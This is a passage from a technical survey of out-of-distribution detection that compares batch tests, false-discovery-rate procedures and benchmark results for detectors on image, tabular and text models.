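| MMD, softmax outputs | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell the two sets apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on softmax outputs worked best overall. For MMD, the best representation came from an untrained autoencoder, which uses random weights to compress each image to 32 numbers. The classifier in the last row did badly on small batches, partly because it needs half of the data for training.

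Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests performed about as well as MMD despite the strict Bonferroni correction. A likely reason is that a confident network puts most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The KS statistic depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect a drop from 0.9999 to 0.999, but this drop is tiny in terms of distance, which is what MMD depends on.

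Diluted shifts were hard to detect, as the formula for power predicts. With KS tests on softmax outputs and batches of 100, the detection rate was 64% when the shift affected every image and 25% when it affected a tenth of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for single inputs may work better on diluted shifts.

Large samples also reveal differences that hardly matter. The tests detected a shift between MNIST's training and test images. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set, and a KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. The difference did not harm the classifier. Photographs of objects from new angles also differed clearly from the reference photographs, yet the classifier remained accurate on them.

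### Batch tests from 2025 and 2026

#### Calibrated disagreement

CALD, the detector in *When to Trust a PFN*, is designed to raise an alarm only when a shift harms accuracy. It works with tabular foundation models, which take a labelled table as part of their input and predict labels for new rows without retraining. CALD briefly fine-tunes the last part of the network to change its original predictions on the new batch while still correctly predicting the labels of a set of ID rows, called the anchor set.

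On an in-distribution (ID) batch, the two goals conflict because the network has to treat similar rows in opposite ways, so its loss on the anchor set stays high. On a batch very different from ID data, the goals interfere less and the anchor loss falls further. CALD flags a batch if its final anchor loss is in the lowest 5% of values from known ID batches.

Each value in this null distribution comes from a whole batch and a separate round of fine-tuning. With the 50 rounds used in the experiments, the proven bound on the false alarm rate is $5\% + 1/51$, or about 7%. The bound does not apply to the main results, because their learning rates were chosen using known OOD data. However, a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection.

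Those results cover fourteen datasets, with batches of 128 rows. Seven of the shifts count as harmful because they lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and the other seven, which lowered it by less or raised it, count as benign. The table averages the published results over the datasets in each group.

| Batch test | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
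| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| MSP | 95% | 45% |
| Two-sample test on softmax outputs | 88% | 47% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

CALD has only a weak advantage over plain MSP. On harmful shifts, the better version of CALD only matches MSP. On benign shifts, its lead comes from one dataset, Adult, where CALD never raised an alarm and MSP always did. Without Adult, the two would raise no alarm on 50% and 52% of benign batches.

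When MMD raises an alarm on a benign shift, it has correctly detected a difference between the distributions. Predicting harm would require a test that measures whether the new inputs fall in regions where the model makes mistakes. *When to Trust a PFN* proves that its own statistic cannot track this perfectly, because the statistic also responds to changes outside those regions.

#### A distance from a probabilistic circuit

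Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test batches without a reference set. A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated distribution from sums and products of simple ones, and each node gives the likelihood of some subset of the variables. For one input, the likelihoods at selected nodes form a vector $L(x)$. The statistic is the distance between the batch's average vector and the expected vector $\mu$:

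$$\Delta = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i) - \mu \right\rVert$$

The circuit's structure makes it possible to compute $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of $L(x)$ exactly. For an ID batch, $\Delta^2$ has mean $\text{tr}(\Sigma)/n$, and its variance can be approximated from $\Sigma$. This mean and variance are enough to set a threshold. The distance that $\Delta$ measures is only a pseudo-metric, because two different distributions with the same average node likelihoods are at distance zero.

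The experiments used five tabular datasets, with one class as ID data and the others as OOD data. Each cell gives the power and the false alarm rate on held-out ID data, for a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

| Batch size | Circuit distance | MMD | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 / 0.037 | 0.028 / 0.023 | 0.119 / 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.716 / 0.065 | 0.681 / 0.071 | 0.352 / 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.987 / 0.086 | 0.979 / 0.166 | 0.608 / 0.091 |
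| 1,000 | 1.000 / 0.178 | 1.000 / 0.807 | 0.851 / 0.753 |

False alarms rise with batch size because the circuit models the ID data imperfectly, and a larger batch makes its errors easier to detect, just as it does a real shift. In the first table of this section, an error of 0.05 standard deviations would produce 7% false alarms with ten inputs and 47% with a thousand. On batches drawn from the circuit itself, the false alarm rate of the circuit distance stayed between 5.9% and 6.7%.

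The comparison at 1,000 inputs puts MMD and typicality at a disadvantage because their reference samples also came from the circuit. Drawing those samples from real ID data would have removed this source of false alarms. The circuit distance also produces false alarms when the circuit models the data poorly. On batches of 1,000 MNIST digits, its false alarm rate was 17.8% at 7 × 7 pixels but 82.3% at the full 28 × 28.

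#### Topological uncertainty

Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a Bayesian neural network. For each input, they treat neighbouring layers as a graph, where a connection's strength is the size of its weight times the activation passing through it. They keep only the maximum spanning tree, which is the strongest set of connections that links all the neurons without a loop. The score is how much the strengths in this tree vary when the network's weights are redrawn from the posterior.

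The test compares the scores of two sets of images. It sorts both, measures how far apart the sorted values are (the Wasserstein distance), and obtains a p-value from a permutation test. Yeh and Yang trained networks on house numbers, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and compared each dataset with three others. Seven of the nine p-values were 0.001, and the other two were 0.012 and 0.026. When both sets came from the same dataset, the p-values were 0.976, 0.946 and 0.053. (The text counts the comparison of house numbers with CIFAR-10 as a failure at the 5% level, although its p-value in the table is 0.026.)

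These nine comparisons are all easy far-OOD cases and include no competing test, so they show little about the method's power relative to other tests. Yeh and Yang also prove that if two sets of images have similar distributions, so do their scores. A large gap between the scores is therefore evidence of a shift, but the theorem does not rule out two very different sets of images having the same distribution of scores.

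### From batches to single inputs

A batch test can detect a shift almost perfectly even when its score is almost useless for any one input. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, a batch of 400 gives a power of 0.99, but the AUROC for single inputs is 0.56. The ID and OOD distributions overlap almost completely, so if the score contains all the relevant information, the Neyman–Pearson lemma rules out a better single-input test. On real data, the circuit distance also has much higher power in batches, with 0.987 for a hundred inputs and 0.040 for one. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues also needed batches to work well.

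A statistic that fails on batches can still work on single inputs. A test on one input that scores three standard deviations too high has a power of 0.91, but if that input is in a batch with 399 ID inputs, a test on the batch mean has a power of 0.07. A batch alarm also does not show whether a given input is OOD, a limit that Rabanser and colleagues state for their framework.

### The false discovery rate across inputs

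To find the OOD inputs in a batch, one can test each input separately, but a 5% false alarm rate may then be too high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and score three standard deviations higher than ID inputs. The test flags about 46 of them, along with about 48 of the 950 ID inputs, so half of the alarms are false. If only five inputs were OOD, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. What matters to someone who reviews every flagged input is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged:

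$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{\text{number of ID inputs flagged}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of inputs flagged})}\right]$$

The BH procedure controls the FDR across $m$ inputs when each hypothesis is that one particular input is ID. In the example, BH with a target FDR of 10% flags about 31 of the 50 OOD inputs and three ID inputs. Its effective p-value cut-off is about 0.0034 instead of 0.05. With a shift of two standard deviations, it flags only about five of the 50 OOD inputs.

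Small BH cut-offs require a large reference set. To flag a single input out of 1,000 at a target of 10%, BH needs that input's p-value to be at most 0.0001, and a conformal p-value can be that small only with at least 9,999 reference inputs. With 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so BH flags either at least ten inputs or none.

The p-values are also dependent, because an unusually low set of reference scores makes all of them too small together. This dependence invalidates Fisher's test but not BH. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the condition that BH needs, called positive regression dependence on a subset. Roughly, a larger p-value for one ID input must not make large values of the other p-values less likely. Conformal p-values with a shared reference set meet this condition, so BH keeps the FDR at or below its target. Like the basic conformal guarantee,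 this one holds on average over reference sets and batches, so the share of false discoveries in one batch can exceed the target.

### Using side information

BH treats all inputs alike, even when some are more likely to be OOD. Network attacks, for instance, may cluster at certain hours. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses such information by dividing each p-value by a weight, which is larger where OOD inputs seem more common. A p-value of 0.02 with a weight of 4 becomes 0.005, so it ranks ahead of a p-value of 0.01 with a weight of 0.5, which becomes 0.02.

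The method learns the weights from the batch itself, and this would break the usual guarantee. To restore it, Sun and colleagues pair each test input with a held-out ID input, its mirror, and give both the same weight. The weights must not depend on which member of a pair is the test input. If the test input is ID, it and its mirror are then equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value. The number of mirrors that beat their partners therefore estimates the number of ID test inputs that beat theirs. For a cut-off $t$, the estimated share of false discoveries is

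$$\hat{H}(t) = \frac{1 + \text{number of mirrors at or below } t \text{ that beat their test input}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of test inputs at or below } t \text{ that beat their mirror})}$$

The method uses the largest $t$ for which this estimate is at most the target, and flags the test inputs counted in the denominator. If 60 test inputs and two mirrors win their pairs below $t$, the estimate is (1 + 2)/60, or 5%. Sun and colleagues prove that the FDR stays at or below the target for any sample size, whether or not the weights are informative.

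The guarantee requires as many mirrors as test inputs, in addition to the data used for training and for computing the p-values. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a method with a 5% target either flags at least 20 inputs or flags none. It therefore suits large batches with many OOD inputs and cannot pick out a single OOD input.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on network traffic with 1,000 attacks hidden among 8,000 to 26,000 harmless records, using the hour of the day as side information. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, it found more attacks than a comparable method that did not use the hour, and the gain was greatest when attacks were rare. The dataset favours the method because attacks peak sharply at certain hours and none occur at 9 am or 5 pm.

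The best score also varied with the number of labelled OOD examples. On a collection of page elements, where text blocks were ID and everything else was OOD, detectors trained only on ID data did better when there were few such examples, and ordinary classifiers did better when there were many. Choosing the score that flags the most inputs in the batch would favour scores that happened to produce many false discoveries. Sun and colleagues instead compare scores after randomly swapping many of the test inputs with their mirrors and reordering the likely outliers by a symmetric rule. The choice then does not depend on which member of a pair is the test input, and the FDR guarantee still holds.

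## What benchmarks show about the relative weight of each choice

Benchmark results can help a designer with limited time decide whether to work on the network, the score or the test, but only where two results differ in a single choice. In such comparisons, changing the OOD data or pairing a score with an unsuitable network often changes AUROC by more than 15 points, while switching between common training objectives usually changes it by less than three. Few published comparisons change only the test.

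### The OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, provides common datasets, trained networks and metrics for comparing detectors on photographs. ImageNet-1K is the usual thousand-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of those classes.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, textures, Places365 |
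| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard and NINCO contain photographs from classes outside ImageNet-1K. Places365 contains scenes, iNaturalist contains nature photographs, and OpenImage-O contains a broad mix of objects. The standard network is a ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, while the networks for ImageNet-1K are a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The main metrics are AUROC and FPR95, alongside the network's accuracy on ID images.

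Each detector outputs one number per image, and both metrics treat a high number as a sign that the image is OOD. Both metrics therefore apply the same one-sided test, with a single threshold, to every detector, so the benchmark can compare scores and networks but not different tests.

### Changing the score or the network

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compares twelve detectors on the three ImageNet-1K networks. The table shows the AUROC of eight of them, averaged over the five OOD sets. The last column gives the difference, in points, between each detector's AUROC on its best network and on its worst.

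| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 1 |
| GEN | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.862 | 2 |
| VNS | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.888 | 2 |
| RMDS++ | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 3 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.648 | 8 |
| AdaScale | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.826 | 10 |
| SCALE | 0.905 | 0.686 | 0.711 | 22 |
| ASH | 0.887 | 0.522 | 0.454 | 43 |

ASH, short for activation shaping, sets most of an input's feature values to zero, enlarges the rest, and computes the energy of the resulting logits. SCALE enlarges the features without removing any, and AdaScale adjusts the enlargement for each input. RMDS++ compares an input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with its distance to the training data as a whole. Kernel PCA measures how poorly the main directions of the training features reconstruct the input's features.

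VNS is Pasarkar and Dieng's own method. It asks how much an input would increase the diversity of each class's training features, then weights the answers by the predicted class probabilities. Their expansion of the formula reveals something simpler. For a class with many training examples, the value is approximately

$$2 - \frac{2\,(u_c^\top h)^2}{\lambda_c}$$

where $h$ is the feature vector rescaled to length one, $u_c$ is the main direction of the class's features, and $\lambda_c$ is the average of $(u_c^\top h)^2$ over its training examples. The score is therefore high when an input's features point further away from the class's main direction than is usual for that class.

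ASH beats MSP by 7 points on ResNet-50 but trails it by 37 points on Swin-T, where it separates OOD from ID inputs slightly worse than chance. Pasarkar and Dieng note that methods like ASH assume larger average activations on ID inputs than on OOD inputs, which need not hold for transformers. But the type of network can't fully explain ASH's poor results, because with CIFAR-10 as ID data it reached only 0.774 on ResNet-18, also a convolutional network, while MSP reached 0.898. The detectors' settings may also contribute, since Pasarkar and Dieng tuned them on images of random noise, and those settings may not work well on photographs.

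Among the four detectors with small gaps (MSP, GEN, VNS and RMDS++), the choice of score matters more than the choice of network. On any one network, the best leads the worst by 6 to 8 points, whereas changing the network shifts each detector's result by at most 3 points. These three networks may be unusually alike in this respect, since MSP's AUROC was 15 points higher on a ViT than on a ResNet-50 in the comparison by Guo and colleagues.

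Combining logits and features also reduces the risk of a bad match. On ResNet-50, multiplying the kernel PCA score by GEN gave 0.874, higher than either score alone. Pasarkar and Dieng compared VNS with three such hybrids, and the four detectors differed by less than 4 points on every ImageNet network. VNS fell from 0.893 to 0.850 on ResNet-50 without its probability weights.

Computing time varied far more than AUROC. Processing one image on ResNet-50, including the network's computation, took 0.59 milliseconds with GEN, 0.78 with VNS and 64.7 with RMDS++.

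### Changing the data

The choice of OOD set makes a large difference even when the network and score are fixed. On ResNet-50, each detector's AUROC varied by at least 0.16 across the five OOD sets. VNS, for example, had an AUROC of 0.984 on iNaturalist and 0.738 on SSB-hard. This comparison excludes the nearest-neighbour detector because its printed results for ResNet-50 and ViT are identical, probably through a copying error.

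The ranking of two statistics can also reverse depending on the OOD set. On the same network, kernel PCA beat MSP by 13 points on textures but trailed it by 32 on SSB-hard. An average over the five sets hides this reversal and gives far-OOD data three fifths of the weight. A designer who expects unfamiliar classes of ordinary objects should look at the near-OOD results separately.

The in-distribution dataset also affects AUROC. On ResNet-18, MSP's average AUROC was 0.898 for CIFAR-10 and 0.786 for CIFAR-100, a difference of about 11 points. The twelve detectors differed by less than 4 points on CIFAR-100, so the choice of detector mattered much less there than the difference between the two tasks.

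### Does the learned representation decide the result?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) conclude in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the learned feature space largely determines how well detection works. They compared about twenty scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned pretrained ViT. The in-distribution data were CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, and CIFAR-100 with both its fine and its coarse class labels.

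AUGRC, one of the two metrics, is the share of test inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. Every accepted OOD input counts as wrong. If a share $\varphi$ of the inputs is OOD and the rest are correctly classified, even a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of $\varphi^2/2$, because the system must accept OOD inputs once it has accepted all the others. This minimum is 0.125 when half the inputs are OOD and 0.02 when a fifth are, so raw values from different datasets are not comparable.

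Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore ranked the scores from best to worst for each combination of ID data, OOD data, training method and metric. They then used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. When the ranks did differ this much, they used pairwise tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, to identify the groups of scores that were statistically tied for the lead. The table lists prominent members of these groups.

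| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID inputs | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| More distant OOD | fDBD, CTM, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

NNGuide uses the training examples nearest to an input, fDBD uses the input's distance to the boundaries between classes, and CTM uses the angle between its features and those typical of a class. GradNorm measures the size of a gradient computed from the network's predictions.

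To explain the pattern, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured neural collapse, a state late in training in which each class's features cluster tightly around their mean and the class means spread out evenly. VGG-13 came close to this state on TinyImageNet. Near collapse, ID features point almost exactly towards a class mean and OOD features tend to fall between the means, which suits CTM. The fine-tuned ViT was further from collapse, so its class means summarized the ID data less well.

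This is good evidence that the best score depends on the network, but weaker evidence that the network matters more than the score, because ranks don't show the size of a difference. A score that leads by a tenth of a point gets the same rank as one that leads by twenty. The two networks also differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the change in rankings could be due to either or both.

### Changing the training objective

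Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 networks with four objectives under the OpenOOD protocol:

- Cross-entropy rewards a high probability for the correct class.
- Average precision (AP) loss rewards ranking the members of a class above all other inputs.
- Prototype loss pulls each input's features towards a learned point for its class.
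- Triplet loss makes an example's features closer to those of another example from its class than to those of an example from a different class, by a set margin.

Each cell gives the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, averaged over five training runs.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.882 / 0.910 | 0.809 / 0.805 | 0.835 / 0.912 |
| AP | 0.888 / 0.923 | 0.793 / 0.777 | 0.825 / 0.905 |
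| Prototype | 0.879 / 0.913 | 0.800 / 0.799 | 0.808 / 0.897 |
| Triplet | 0.889 / 0.923 | 0.770 / 0.805 | 0.744 / 0.847 |

Genç and colleagues warn that the score changes along with the objective. For instance, triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training example, while the others used MSP or entropy. But cross-entropy and AP both used entropy on all three datasets, so comparing them isolates the objective, apart from small differences in learning rate. AP did better than cross-entropy by 0.6 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and worse by 0.6 to 2.8 points on the other two datasets.

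Only triplet loss made a large difference, scoring 9 points below cross-entropy on ImageNet-200's near-OOD data. But networks trained with it classified just 68% of ID images correctly, compared with 87% for cross-entropy, so their features were probably worse for recognising unknown classes too.

The small differences between these objectives suggest that retraining an ordinary cross-entropy network with another common objective would do little to improve detection. They do not imply that training is unimportant, because none of these objectives uses OOD data or was designed for detection.

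### Semantic and background shift in text

An earlier study of text offers an explanation for why different scores win on different data. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide an input into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not. In a film review, words of praise are semantic and the word "film" is background. If the two parts are independent, a perfect classifier gives

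$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The class probabilities no longer depend on the background, so no score based on them can respond to a change in it. The likelihood depends on both the background and the rest of the input, which is why Ren and colleagues divided out the background's contribution.

Arora and colleagues compared MSP, a confidence score, with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. They call MSP a "calibration method", but the comparison involves no recalibration. The table shows the AUROC on some of their fourteen dataset pairs.

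| ID data → OOD data | Shift | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics → other news topics | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Four Wikipedia categories → other categories | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) → business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| Inference questions (MNLI) → inference questions (RTE) | Background | 0.765 | 0.680 |

MSP won on both semantic pairs, and perplexity won on eleven of the twelve background pairs, all except the one in the last row. The experiments varied the model along with the score, since MSP came from a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier and perplexity from the language model GPT-2. But Arora and colleagues also ran a simulation with known distributions, where both scores were exact, and confidence again did not respond to background shifts.

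The film-review classifier classified 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than on its own test data. As with SNLI earlier, a detector that rejected all of these reviews would mostly discard correct predictions.

### Why rankings do not transfer

If the best score depends on the network, the ID data and the kind of shift, a ranking from one benchmark should often not hold on another. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *No True State-of-the-Art?* with a ResNet-34 and sixteen pairs of ID and OOD datasets. No method performed best on every pair, although some came close. The Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on fourteen pairs and ODIN on twelve.

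When Tajwar and colleagues repeated the experiments with 10% of the training data, the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on only seven pairs and ODIN on three. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few examples. However, the smaller training set also produced a different network, which may have contributed to the result. When Pasarkar and Dieng kept the networks fixed and fitted VNS to 1% of the ImageNet training data, its AUROC did not fall. VNS needs only one main direction per class, which is much easier to estimate than a full covariance matrix.

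Two artificial datasets by Tajwar and colleagues show that the better test statistic can depend on where the OOD points lie. In the first, the OOD points are far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few ID outliers, and MSP has an AUROC of 1 while distance has an AUROC of 0.325.

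#### Zero-shot detectors

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found similar reversals in vision-language models such as CLIP. These models measure the similarity between an image and a piece of text, so they can classify images from a list of class names without further training. The study compared seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets with CLIP, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. In a smaller comparison, switching between three vision-language models changed the best detector in seven of thirteen cases.

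The table shows the FPR95 of four detectors that use CLIP. MCM applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and the class names and takes the maximum probability.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum similarity | 72.7% | 14.5% | 61.5% | 23.5% |
| MCM | 60.0% | 19.4% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.6% | 18.1% | 37.7% | 0.2% |
| NegLabel | 46.2% | 36.1% | 88.7% | 69.0% |

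The Mahalanobis distance is nearly perfect on MNIST and practically useless on ImageNet-1K. Someone who tested only on ImageNet would choose NegLabel, which is the worst of the four on every other dataset in the table. (The OOD images also change from column to column, so the ID data may not explain every difference.)

De la Jara and colleagues trace many reversals to the level of the similarities, which is the highest similarity, and their sharpness, which is the gap between the highest similarity and the average. The maximum similarity measures level, while MCM in practice measures sharpness, for the same reason that ODIN at a high temperature ranks inputs by the mean gap between logits. On a collection of bird photographs, the maximum similarity had an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM.

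The list of class names can also affect the ranking. When De la Jara and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet classes, the maximum similarity fell further behind MCM as the list grew, probably because a longer list is more likely to contain a name that happens to match an OOD image.

NegLabel adds words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, that are unlike the ID class names, and treats an image that matches these words well as OOD. The words act as a guess about $p_{out}$ that hardly adapts to the task, since about nine tenths of the selected words were the same as for ImageNet. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38.4 points higher on MNIST.

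### Errors in the OOD data

Some differences between detectors come from mistakes in the test data. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph in ImageNet and in Places, a scene dataset that ImageNet studies often use as OOD data. *In or Out?* found that most images in some widely used OOD sets contain objects from the ID classes, and introduced NINCO as a hand-checked replacement.

If the mislabelled images are ordinary ID images and make up a share $c$ of the OOD set, a perfect detector ranks each of them above a random ID image only half of the time, so its AUROC is $1 - c/2$. With $c = 0.5$, that is 0.75. A detector that responds to the style of a photograph collection could score higher, for a reason unrelated to unknown objects.

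*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector that switched off random parts of a document classifier and recorded how the features moved. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 0.326, but memos had mistakenly been included in both the classifier's training data and the ID data used to fit the detector. After Balachandran removed the memos from training and refitted the detector, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

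| Detector, memos as OOD | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier given OOD labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

Because the memos were in the training data, the original result compared in-distribution classes with each other. If each trained class were treated as "OOD" in turn, a fixed detector's AUROCs would average 0.5, because each pair of classes would appear once in each order. Memos fell below 0.5 because the detector scored them as more typical than the other documents. The linear classifier could separate memos from the other documents perfectly because the network had learned to do so.

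Balachandran proposes suspecting a leak when a supervised classifier separates the OOD class almost perfectly but no detector fitted to ID data scores above 0.65. In experiments with known leaks, this rule detected 18 of 20 and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It also flagged one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which he considers hard rather than contaminated. The work is a single-author preprint, but its results suggest that such leaks are rare in standard benchmarks.

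### Comparisons that change only the test

Benchmarks that require a continuous score are poorly suited to evaluating other kinds of test. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) started from a method that draws boxes around the training features of each class and rejects any input that falls outside all the boxes of its predicted class. Because a yes-or-no answer is hard to compare with other detectors, they replaced it with the number of feature values outside the closest-fitting box. Rejecting any input with at least one value outside is equivalent to the original test, but AUROC averages over all the other thresholds as well.

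De la Jara and colleagues compared tests on fixed statistics, which few studies do. Their detector converts an existing score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ID images, and flags an image if any of the three is extreme enough, much like Bonferroni's rule. With MCM as the existing score, they also kept this rule but replaced the level and sharpness with other statistics. The FPR95 figures give equal weight to ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST.

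| Statistics combined with MCM | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 42.6% |
| Random noise | 54.1% |
| Entropy | 47.2% |
| Sharpness | 37.5% |
| Level | 32.0% |
| Level and sharpness | 30.5% |

In this comparison, the choice of statistics mattered far more than the rule for combining them. Changing the statistics under a fixed rule moved FPR95 by more than 23 points. Simes' and Fisher's rules did only marginally better than the original rule when applied to the same statistics.

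Earlier sections describe the other comparisons that keep the scores fixed. Changing the rule for combining contrastive scores made little difference. Using separate null distributions for different kinds of box, or a two-sided test on a flow's likelihood, sometimes raised AUROC a lot. The large gains came where the original test rejected the wrong tail or compared inputs with an unsuitable reference group.

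If ASH's scores on Swin-T were Gaussian with equal spread on ID and OOD images, a two-sided test would raise its AUROC only from 0.454 to 0.504. Replacing ASH with MSP raises the AUROC to 0.825.
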